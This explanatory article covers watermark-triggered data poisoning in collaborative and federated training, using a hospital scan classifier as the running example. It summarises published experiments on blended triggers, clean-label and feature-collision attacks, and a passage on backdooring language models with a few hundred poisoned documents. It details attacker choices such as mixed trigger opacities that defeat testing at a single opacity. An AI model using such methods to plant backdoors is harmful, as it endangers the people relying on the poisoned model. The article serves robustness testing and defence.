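# Watermark-triggered data poisoning in collaborative training, and testing a model's robustness to watermarked inputs

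## What watermarks, poisoned data and collaborative training are

Watermark-triggered data poisoning is an attack on machine-learning models that several parties train together. One party adds a watermark, such as a faint logo, to some of its training examples. The finished model then gives the answer that party chose whenever an input contains the watermark, and works normally otherwise.

Suppose five hospitals want a classifier that sorts chest scans into "tumour" and "clear". None of them has enough scans alone, so they train one model together. An employee at one hospital takes a few hundred scans that show tumours, lays a faint logo over each and changes the label to "clear". The other four hospitals contribute unaltered data. The joint model does well on the test scans, and all five hospitals adopt it. But it labels a scan with a tumour "clear" when the scan carries the logo, so anyone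 who knows the logo can add it to a scan to make the model miss a tumour.

### How a classifier learns, and what poisoning changes

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class, and the most probable class is its answer. Training sets the parameters. The developer supplies examples, each consisting of an image $x_i$ and a label $z_i$, and an algorithm searches for the parameters that bring the total error down. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the first papers on this kind of attack, write the goal as

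$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\Theta$, $S$ is the number of examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label.

This sum doesn't depend on who supplied an example or whether its label is true. A scan with a logo and the false label "clear" counts as much as a correctly labelled one, and parameters that associate the logo with "clear" make the sum smaller. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by changing or adding training examples to change what the trained model does.

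The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies poisoning partly by the attacker's aim. Availability poisoning spoils a model for all its users, while targeted poisoning changes its answer on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to link a pattern, called the trigger, to an output the attacker has picked, called the target class. In the hospital case, the logo is the trigger and "clear" is the target class. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as an employee with access to the building.

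The hospital employee changed labels, so a radiologist who opened the files could notice a tumour marked "clear". In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a label that looks correct to a person. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes changed labels as generally easier to detect, because the example and its label visibly don't match. However, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST.

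Few real poisoning attacks have been documented. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; mass mailings that attackers sent to mislead Gmail's spam filter; and doctored ransomware samples on the virus-sharing service VirusTotal. In each case the operator kept updating the model after release, and the attackers supplied data used in the updates. None of these attacks used a watermark as a trigger, and the evidence on watermark triggers comes from experiments.

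Poisoning interferes with a model's training, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that was trained honestly. To make one from an image, the attacker computes a small change to the pixels that pushes the image across the model's boundary between two classes. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) explains that adversarial examples exploit the model's existing boundaries, while a backdoor attack moves them.

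They also conclude that someone who uses a pixel pattern as a trigger has to poison the training and then mark the input, whereas an adversarial example needs only the change to the input. A backdoor does have the advantage of taking less effort at the moment of use. An adversarial example usually has to be computed for one image and one model, using the model's parameters or a series of queries to it, while a logo is ready in advance and can be added to any scan. That advantage is limited, because researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make an unpoisoned model misclassify most images. Since a pattern can cause errors without poisoning, experiments on poisoned models need a clean-trained model as a control, meaning the same model trained in the same way without the attack.

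### Three meanings of "watermark"

In the hospital case, the watermark is a pattern that somebody adds to an input. It may be visible or invisible, and it can be an image, a phrase in a text or a sound in a recording. Its opacity is its share of the blended input, from 0 (absent) to 1 (covers the input). Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, uses "watermarking attack" more narrowly, to mean superimposing a chosen target image on training images without changing their labels. Qiu also points out that the attacker faces a trade-off, because a more opaque watermark is easier for a person to spot. This applies to the broader sense too.

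An ownership mark instead serves to prove who owns a model or a dataset. Owners sometimes build the mark from a backdoor. The owner trains the model to react unusually to certain secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy reacts the same way. This technique can be confused with the attack because the two overlap, but the owner wants the reaction to do no harm. *StealthMark* (2026) applies it to medical segmentation models, which outline organs or lesions in a scan. *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (2024) lets participants in joint training use it.

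Provenance marks are signals that a developer builds into AI-generated images, text or audio so that software can later recognise the content as machine-made. Google DeepMind's SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by 2025. These marks are not meant to change a classifier's answer.

"Watermark" on its own will mean a pattern added to an input. Ownership marks and provenance marks keep their full names.

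### Forms of collaborative training

The simplest way to train a model together is to pool the data. Every party copies its examples to one place, where one of the parties or a contractor trains the model. Whoever runs the training can inspect any example, which helps them catch suspicious logos but also makes hospitals hesitant to take part.

Federated learning trains a shared model without copying the participants' data to one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it for data on mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Participants keep their examples and send only model changes, which a central server combines. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the phone setting, with up to ten billion devices, from a "cross-silo" setting, with typically 2 to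 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks. In both, the server organises the training and never receives the raw data.

Participants can also exchange models directly with one another, without a server. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2021) describes a scheme in which each node repeatedly performs several updates on its own data and then communicates several times with other nodes. More communication brings the nodes' models closer together but uses more bandwidth.

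With a server, training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model to some or all participants. Each trains it further on its own examples and returns the result, and the server averages what comes back. The federated averaging rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big(w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t\big)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters of the shared model at the start of round $t$, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ for the parameters after participant $k$ has trained, $n_k$ for the number of examples that participant holds, and $n$ for the total over the participants in the round. The difference in brackets is the participant's update. In words, the new model is the old one plus the weighted mean of the updates. Because the weights add up to one, this equals the weighted mean of the participants' models, which is the form McMahan and colleagues use.

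If five hospitals hold 2,000 scans each, every update has a weight of 0.2. If one holds 8,000 and the other four hold 500 each, the large hospital's update has a weight of 0.8. Some systems don't weight by size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues multiply the plain sum of the updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ here counts all participants, including those inactive in that round, and $\eta$ is a step size set by the server. With 100 participants, 10 of them active, and $\eta = 1$, each update has a weight of 0.01. With $\eta = 10$, the weight is 0.1 and the new model is the simple average of the ten submitted models.

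McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of separately trained networks gives a usable model. They used pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, with each network trained on a different set of 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Every round of federated averaging starts from a shared model, so the updates combine well. A poisoned update also starts from that model, and federated averaging combines it with the others in the same way.

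### What the attacker controls, sees and wants

The attacker here is one participant, or a few acting together. When the parties pool their data, the attacker controls only its own examples and their labels. In federated learning it can control more. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let their attacker choose the settings of its local training, edit the model's parameters before sending them, and change tactics from round to round. Using these extra powers is called model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker runs the prescribed training program faithfully, but on manipulated data. Neither kind of attacker can change the server's averaging rule or the training of the honest participants.

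The attacker does not see the other participants' data. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker also knows nothing about the model. That assumption is stricter than necessary in federated learning, because the server sends every active participant the current model.

In federated learning, the server defending the model cannot see the participants' training examples. If it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined updates, it cannot inspect any single participant's update either. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning, also assumes that the server has no clean data to check the model with.

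The attacker wants the model to assign watermarked inputs to the target class but stay accurate on all other inputs, so that nobody has a reason to reject it. In federated learning, the attacker also wants the backdoor to survive later rounds of training by honest participants.

The amount of poison an attacker may use varies widely between studies. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned examples among roughly 600,000, less than 0.01%, for a success rate above 90% on face recognition. In the standard test of *BackFed*, the attacker controls 10% of the participants and poisons 20 of the 64 examples in each of their training batches, or about 3% of all examples if the participants hold equal amounts. This attacker is also allowed to tamper with the training settings, so success rates from the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

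### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works, and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), a study of backdoors in federated learning, gives them as the usual pair. Clean accuracy is the share of unmarked test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of watermarked inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class:

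$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y \neq t \ \text{and}\ f(\tilde{x}) = t\}}{\#\{x : y \neq t\}}$$

where $y$ is the true class of input $x$, $\tilde{x}$ is the same input with the watermark, $f$ is the model and $t$ is the target class. Inputs that belong to the target class stay out of the count, because "clear" is the right answer for a clear scan and proves nothing about the logo. If the tester puts the logo on 1,000 tumour scans and the model calls 930 of them "clear", the rate is 93%. A clean-trained model would get some of those scans wrong as well. Its share, the accidental trigger rate, is the baseline for judging the 93%. (Accuracy deviation, the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy on watermarked inputs, counts lost right answers whatever the wrong answer is.)

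High clean accuracy does not rule out a backdoor, because the clean test set contains no watermarked inputs and so doesn't show how the model handles them. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored digit classifiers, one for every pair of true digit and target digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the clean-trained network, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's digit at least 99.91% of the time. The attacker in this experiment ran the whole training process, which is more control than a hospital in a consortium has.

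*Federated Art Chase* (2026) compares label flipping with a backdoor in a setting closer to the hospital case, a federated image classifier with "circle" and "donut" among its classes. Plain label flipping taught the model to call circles donuts. Because circles made up 500 of the 5,000 clean test images, complete success would lower clean accuracy by about ten points, and in one run accuracy fell to 87.92%. A routine test detects this damage because it affects ordinary images. With a backdoor, attack success grew steadily as the experimenters strengthened the attack, while final clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 points of the control under federated averaging.

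Backdoors sometimes lower a model's accuracy on clean data. In a traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a model to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small picture of a bomb. The trigger worked on 94.2% of marked stop signs. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which few users would question, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A class-by-class check would have revealed the problem if the user had a clean-trained model for comparison. Five hospitals that have trained only the joint model would not have a clean-trained model to compare it with.

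## How a blended watermark with a changed label becomes a trigger

The hospital employee chooses a logo and a target class, blends the logo into copies of some tumour scans, relabels the copies as the target class and adds them to the training data. Later, blending the logo into a scan in the same way sets off the backdoor.

Blending is a weighted average of two images, taken pixel by pixel:

$$x' = a\,k + (1-a)\,x$$

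Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the pattern at the same size, $a$ is the opacity and $x'$ is the marked image. For example, suppose a greyscale scan has pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and at one point the scan has the value 200 and the logo has 40. At an opacity of 0.2, the marked pixel is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 200 = 168, clearly darker than the original. At 0.02 it is 196.8, or 197 after rounding, and no pixel can change by more than about five levels. A person would struggle to see this, but the classifier still receives the changed values.

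### The face-recognition experiment

The formula comes from Chen and colleagues, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) credits them with showing that blending makes a trigger less conspicuous. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch to identify the person in a photo, using about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people.

They tried two patterns: a Hello Kitty cartoon, and an image of random noise in which every pixel has a random value. They blended one pattern into faces from a separate pool and gave all of these faces the name of one randomly chosen person. After training, they blended the pattern into the unaltered faces and counted how often the model gave the target's name with a probability above 0.85. These are some of the results:

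| Pattern | Training opacity | Poisoned examples | Success at test opacity 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | – | 97.26% |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | – | 97.13% |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.01% | 99.92% | – | 95.59% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% | 97.72% |

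The paper's headline figures for 115 poisoned examples are 83% with the cartoon and over 97% with the noise. Both depend on a stronger mark at test time than in training. The cartoon had an opacity of 0.02 in the poisoned examples and 0.2 in the test images, where Chen and colleagues call it clearly visible. The noise had an opacity of 0.2 in training, which they found hard to notice, and 0.5 at test time, when half of the image is noise. With noise at 0.2 in both places, 115 examples gave 53.74%. An attacker whose test images also have to look normal would therefore need many more than 115 examples to reach the headline figures.

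The difference in opacity was deliberate. The attacker prefers a faint mark in the training data because someone may inspect that data. At test time the attacker controls the input and can use a stronger mark.

The 115 poisoned examples are about 0.02% of the data, but they would be about a fifth of the photos under an average target's name, since the average person in the set has about 470 photos. Chen and colleagues argue that counting photos per name would still not expose the attack, because the number of photos per person already varied widely in the unaltered set.

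The same network had a clean accuracy of 97.83% without poisoning. Across all the blended attacks, clean accuracy ranged from 95.59% to 97.90%. It fell most when many poisoned examples carried a very faint mark. With 1,154 cartoon examples, it dropped 2.2 points at a training opacity of 0.02 but only 0.6 points at 0.05. This is probably because a face with a very faint mark is almost the same as an ordinary photo of that person, so it acts partly like an ordinary mislabeled photo.

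The backdoor was also specific to its pattern. The model never output the target's name for a different pattern, but it always did for the right pattern shown without a face.

### A toy model of what training picks up

A linear classifier shows why training attaches the label to the mark. It gives each class a score by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding up the products. Let $w$ be the target class's weights minus the true class's weights. The sum of products $w \cdot x$ is then positive when the target class beats the true class. On a clean image that the model classifies correctly, $w \cdot x = -m$, where $m$ is the margin by which the true class wins. Putting the blended image into the same sum gives

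$$w \cdot x' = a\,(w \cdot k) - (1-a)\,m$$

so the prediction flips when $a\,(w \cdot k) > (1-a)\,m$, or equivalently when

$$a > \frac{m}{m + w \cdot k}$$

If the model's response to the pattern, $w \cdot k$, is 10 and the margin is 2, the threshold opacity is 2/12, or about 0.17. At an opacity of 0.1, the pattern contributes 1 against a remaining margin of 1.8, so the answer stays correct. At 0.2, it contributes 2 against 1.6, and the answer flips. A stronger mark at test time both adds more of the pattern and weakens the evidence for the true class. Images with larger margins need a more opaque mark (a margin of 5 raises the threshold to 0.33), so the attack's success rate rises gradually as opacity increases.

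In a clean-trained model, $w \cdot k$ has no particular reason to be large. Poisoning makes it large. When the model gets an example of the target class wrong, the training algorithm moves $w$ towards that example's pixels, and when it gets an example of the true class wrong, it moves $w$ away from them. A poisoned example is part face and part pattern. The face part receives pushes in both directions, because unaltered photos of the same person carry the right name. The pattern appears only with the target label, so all its pushes point the same way and add up. The pattern becomes a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. (If the label is already correct, the face alone can explain it and the pattern gets a weaker push.)

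In the toy model, to fit a poisoned example with opacity $a$ and margin 2, training has to raise $w \cdot k$ above $2(1-a)/a$, which is 8 at an opacity of 0.2 but 98 at 0.02. A model that fits the faint examples therefore reacts very strongly to the pattern. A test mark with opacity 0.2 now contributes 19.6 against a remaining margin of 1.6. But faint examples are hard to fit, because each one pushes the weights only slightly towards the pattern. With too few examples or too faint a mark, training never raises $w \cdot k$ to the required value.

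Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a related result with a single poisoned example. Their attacker picks a random direction in the space of inputs and submits one example pointing that way, with the target label. At test time the attacker adds a multiple of that example to the input, without fading the original as blending does. The learner minimises

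$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\, w \cdot x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 for the two classes and $C$ sets how much errors count against the size of the weights. The backdoor takes hold with high probability if the length $r$ of the poisoned example (the square root of the sum of its squared values) satisfies

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

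Here $n$ is the size of the training set, $R$ is the length of the longest clean example, and $\tau$ is an upper bound on how far any clean example points in the poisoned direction. If no clean example has a component in that direction, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$, regardless of the amount of clean data.

In that case, the poisoned classifier also gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one, because one part of the weights handles clean inputs and a separate part handles the mark. The trigger Gu and colleagues used comes close to this ideal because it was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every unaltered digit.

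Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to a class of neural networks, and in their experiments one example was enough for complete success. But the marks could be very large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the test mark, measured as a vector, was about four times as long as the largest clean image. They did not study whether anyone would notice the marks. The result shows that one example can be enough in principle, but it provides little evidence about faint watermarks.

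### Training opacity and test opacity

Researchers used to treat any difference between the training mark and the test mark as a weakness of the attack. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) reported that backdoors become unreliable when the trigger's appearance or position changes, and explored using this as a defence. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of several training and test strengths and found that it matters whether the mark is stronger or weaker at test time than in training.

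One of their tests used the Hello Kitty cartoon on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They poisoned 2,500 of the images (5%). In the table, a rate near 10% means the mark had no effect, since one test image in ten belongs to the target class anyway.

| Training opacity | Success at test opacity 0.05 | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
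| 0.01 | 11.18% | 11.48% | 15.52% | 37.92% |
| 0.05 | 46.07% | 82.24% | 94.12% | 88.54% |
| 0.07 | 50.20% | 94.14% | 99.32% | 98.95% |
| 0.1 | 20.85% | 89.85% | 99.80% | 99.98% |
| 0.2 | 10.95% | 21.13% | 99.37% | 100.00% |
| 0.3 | 10.13% | 10.19% | 56.20% | 99.89% |

A test mark of strength 0.1 worked on 94% of images when the training mark was 0.07, but on almost none when the training mark was 0.3. This fits the toy model. Training on a strong mark stops once the response to the pattern is large enough for that strength, so a weaker mark has too little effect. Training on a faint mark makes the model learn a larger response, unless the mark is so faint (0.01 here) that the model hardly learns it.

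The usable range depends on the pattern. At a training opacity of 0.05, random noise reached at most about 18% at any test strength, while the cartoon reached 94%. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar difference on faces. Lin and colleagues also found that fainter training marks tended to reduce clean accuracy more, although the loss stayed below two points.

The face-recognition experiment had already used the deliberate mismatch in 2017, although Lin and colleagues present it as a departure from common practice. They add the full grid and a way around the trade-off. With a small white square as the mark and 10% of the data poisoned, the best attack that used a single training opacity had a success rate of 10.61% at its worst test opacity. Setting the mark's opacity to 0.7 in half of the poisoned examples and 0.1 in the other half raised that worst case to 92.77%. A tester who tries a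 suspected mark at only one opacity can therefore miss a backdoor, depending on how the attacker trained the model.

### Where a deep network departs from the toy model

In a linear model, a stronger watermark always pushes the output further towards the target label. A deep network passes the image through many layers, so its response may not grow steadily with the watermark's strength. In the table above, the model trained with a watermark opacity of 0.05 responded less to the watermark at an opacity of 0.3 than at 0.2.

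The mark's size matters more than its opacity here. Lin and colleagues poisoned a classifier of celebrity portraits with a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide. The trigger worked on 99.79% of test images at that width but on only 34.11% at 24 pixels, and a rate of about 28% would mean it had no effect. They attribute the drop to the small overlap between the two versions of the patch. Making a mark stronger reliably helps the attacker only if it remains the same mark in the same place.

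A deep network's output can also depend on both the mark and the content. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label every marked digit as the next one up, so that a marked 3 became a 4. It did so more than 99% of the time. A linear model can't learn this rule, because the mark adds the same fixed amounts to its class scores whatever the digit is. This can favour one class over the others, but it can't move each digit to the next.

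Gu and colleagues examined how their networks detected the trigger. In the digit classifier, some filters in the first layer (small detectors that slide across the image) had specialised in the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The researchers suggest that this network learned to detect the trigger over several layers because it appeared at many sizes and angles.

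To test the role of these neurons, they multiplied the neurons' input weights by 20 and then retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The multiplication lowered accuracy on marked signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs by less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. So these neurons are responsible for much of the backdoor's effect, but they also affect the classification of clean signs.

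### Small patches and worn objects

A blended watermark covers the whole image faintly. The older design, from Gu and colleagues, is a small opaque patch. Besides the bomb, they tried a yellow square and a flower on traffic signs, each about the size of a Post-it note, and both worked almost as well. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

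Such a patch is visible to anyone who looks at the image, but a low-opacity blend may pass inspection. Some patterns must be fainter than others to go unnoticed. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a study of backdoors in the image-and-text model CLIP, uses random noise at an opacity of 0.2 but coloured stripes at only 0.03, because stronger stripes would be more visible.

A blended mark requires the attacker to edit the whole image file, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. That person can wear glasses, so Chen and colleagues pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned examples gave a success rate of about 90%. The rate hardly changed when they made the sunglasses faint in training (opacity 0.2) and fully opaque at test time. Black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many examples as sunglasses, and with 57 examples even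 the large version worked only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues think sunglasses work better because they change a larger area of the face.

Real glasses gave less consistent results. Five friends posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, from five angles each. The model was trained on photos of four of them, plus digitally edited faces, and then tested on photos of the fifth. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for complete success for two of the five friends, but even 200 were not enough for the other three.

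These experiments don't establish that one type of mark needs fewer examples than another. Gu and colleagues reported success on digits when 10% of the training images were poisoned, but they weren't looking for the smallest share that would work. The gap between the two kinds of glasses is larger than the gap between sunglasses and the blended cartoon.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

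The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model's earlier training. Chen and colleagues repeated their attack on VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers had already been trained on clean faces, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. This is close to the toy model, except that the linear classifier works on fixed features instead of pixels. Random noise, blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time, now needed 11 examples for 99.86% success. The cartoon, blended at 0.05 and 0.2, needed 1,154 for 92.70%. The clean early layers made the noise attack easier and the cartoon attack harder, presumably because noise stands out in features built for faces.

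Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage of the training data, which is how most researchers described the amount of poison until recently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The backdoor made a model's output much less predictable when the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

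*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs of an agent based on the language model Qwen3-4B. It counted a backdoor as installed when the success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. Success showed no steady trend as the percentage of poisoned examples increased.

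A possible reason, based on the toy model, is that clean examples don't contain the pattern, so adding more of them does little to weaken the link between pattern and label. This reasoning is weaker when clean data partly resemble the mark. In that case, according to the bound from Peinemann and colleagues, the poison strength that guarantees success grows with the amount of clean data. Clean scans would therefore interfere little with a logo in an otherwise empty corner, but more with a texture that resembles tissue.

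The counts don't carry over from one task to another. They range from 11 to more than 1,000 in these experiments, and the two studies that separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their percentage both used text. Chen and colleagues kept their clean set fixed, so their face results can't show which of the two matters for images. If the pattern holds for scans, hospitals that pool their data can't rely on the size of the pool for protection, because a few hundred poisoned scans would be about as dangerous among a million as among ten thousand. In federated learning, averaging dilutes the poison in a different way.

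## Watermarks on correctly labelled data and marks people do not notice

The hospital employee could avoid false labels by adding the logo only to scans that really are clear. The logo would still appear only with the label "clear". *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes this as the way to build a clean-label backdoor. The attacker marks only examples of the target class and hopes the model will link the mark with that class.

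### Why a correct label makes a weaker trigger

In the toy model, training increases a mark's influence only slightly when the label is already correct, because there is little error to correct. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in models that take both images and text, likewise describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with changed labels.

An attacker can make up for this by marking more examples. They can also make the image itself harder to classify by applying small pixel changes computed to mislead a model. They then add the mark, which is an easier clue for the model to learn than the altered image. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* uses both methods.

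*Narcissus* (2022) changes the mark instead, on the grounds that an arbitrary logo has nothing to do with the target class. The attacker trains a substitute model on examples of the target class and on unrelated public images, then searches for one pattern that raises the model's confidence in the target class across all the examples of that class. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and changed no pixel value in the poisoned images by more than 16 of 255 levels. The attack success rate was 95.04% and the clean accuracy was 94.69%. A pattern designed in this way may also affect an unpoisoned model, so the clean-trained control matters even more here than for a logo.

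Clean-label attacks require more skill than relabelling attacks, which need only a logo and an image editor. *Checkerboard* (2026) compares its own attack with ten earlier clean-label attacks, nine of which use machine learning to make the poison.

### Poisoning a model against one chosen image

An attacker may care about a single input. Suppose the employee wants the joint model to miss the tumour in one patient's scan, but can't alter that scan when the hospital submits it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack for this situation that uses correctly labelled images and, in one version, a watermark.

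The attacker takes the chosen image $t$, for example a bird that the model should call a dog, and a base image $b$ from the target class, here an ordinary dog. It then computes a poisoned image $p$:

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the features of image $x$, the values in the network's last layer before the class scores. The first term brings the features of the poisoned image closer to those of the bird. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The computation alternates between a small step that reduces the distance in features and a small step back towards the original dog. Shafahi and colleagues call the result a feature collision. A person looking at $p$ sees a dog and labels it "dog", but the network computes almost the same features for it as for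 the bird.

An unpoisoned network would therefore classify $p$ as a bird. When the victim retrains the network with $p$ labelled "dog", the boundary between the classes has to move to put $p$ on the dog side. The bird image has nearly the same features as $p$, so it usually ends up on that side too.

One poisoned image is enough if the victim retrains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with InceptionV3, a pretrained network whose last layer they retrained to separate dogs from fish. All 1,099 attacks, each against a different test image, succeeded. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison.

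### Why the attack needs an overlay when the whole network is retrained

A single poisoned image failed to make a network call an airplane a frog when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers. The network was a small version of AlexNet with a clean accuracy of 74.5% on CIFAR-10. Retraining changed the earlier layers but hardly moved the boundary in the last layer. The poisoned frog's features became similar to those of other frogs again, while the airplane's features stayed similar to those of other airplanes. The match between the two images' features had relied on flaws in how the early layers processed pixels, and retraining corrected those flaws.

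To prevent this, the researchers blended the chosen image into the base images before computing the collision. They used the blending formula from the face-recognition attack, with the airplane as the pattern and an opacity of 20% or 30%. The poisoned frog images then contained a faint airplane. If an early layer responds to the airplane's shape, it also responds to this faint copy, which makes the airplane image much harder to separate from the poisons.

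The attack also needs many different base images. If the only base image is one frog, the network can learn to recognise that frog. Fifty poisons made from 50 different frogs have little in common except the label and the faint airplane. Retraining pulls the features of all 50 poisons towards those of the frogs, and the airplane's features often move with them.

The toy model suggests why the overlay and the collision work together. The airplane takes the place of the logo, and because it appears in all the poisons, the training updates that link it to the frog label add up. Chen and colleagues found that their face-recognition model gave the target's name to the pattern shown without a face. Here the attacker wants the airplane alone to be labelled a frog, so a similar effect helps the attack. A correctly labelled frog normally gives the network little error to correct, but the collision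 creates that error by making the network mistake the frog for an airplane at the start of retraining.

### How often it worked

With 50 poisoned dogs, about 0.1% of the training data, the network called the chosen bird a dog in about 60% of trials. The attack succeeded more often with more poisons and less often with a fainter overlay. In a second test, 50 poisoned frogs worked on 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues then attacked the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the lowest confidence, and succeeded on 70%. An image far from the rest of its class should be easier to move across a class boundary. However, the random group had only 30 trials, so part of the 17-point gap may be chance.

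These percentages measure something different from the attack success rates reported so far, which give the share of marked inputs that trigger the attack in one poisoned model. In this experiment, every trial had its own chosen image, set of poisons and retrained network, so 60% is the chance that an attack succeeds.

In an ablation, Shafahi and colleagues removed one ingredient of the attack at a time. The attack failed without the overlay, without the collision, and when all 50 poisons came from the same base image. They showed this for a single airplane, to which the network had given a probability of only about 70% before the attack. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues also call the overlay critical and report that feature collision fails without it.

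Whether the poisons look clean depends on the images. Shafahi and colleagues consider a 30% overlay often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 and a 50% overlay noticeable. They concede that the poisoned frogs looked less natural than the poisoned dogs. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a second patient's ribs overlaid at 30% opacity would probably be easier to spot in a full-size scan. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the collision attack and shows a poisoned cat that is no longer recognisable.

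### An overlay in training is not a trigger

Shafahi and colleagues call their overlay "watermarking", and Chen and colleagues' blended cartoon is also a watermark, but only the cartoon is a trigger that the attacker must add again at test time. Shafahi and colleagues' overlaid airplane appears only in the training data, and their attack changes the model's prediction for one unaltered test image.

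A tester who puts suspicious logos on test scans would not find this attack, because no logo triggers it. Average accuracy doesn't reveal it either, since one wrong answer barely changes the average.

The attack is also much more fragile than a trigger. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' reproduction of the original conditions, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials. When they added random crops and mirror images to the training, as is standard practice, the rate fell to 51%. When they left the training unchanged but mirrored the chosen image, it fell to 7%. An employee who poisoned a model to misclassify one scan probably could not rely on it to misclassify a second scan of the same patient taken from a slightly different position.

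They also tested 500 poisons on networks trained from random starting parameters, and the attack succeeded 1.33% of the time. That test limited each pixel's change to 8 of 255 levels, whereas a 30% overlay can change a pixel by up to 76, so the result is weak evidence about the attack with its overlay. But feature collision also failed when Huang and colleagues trained networks from scratch, at every number of poisons they tried. The attacker must be able to compute the network's features beforehand, and a network that starts from random parameters has not yet learned them.

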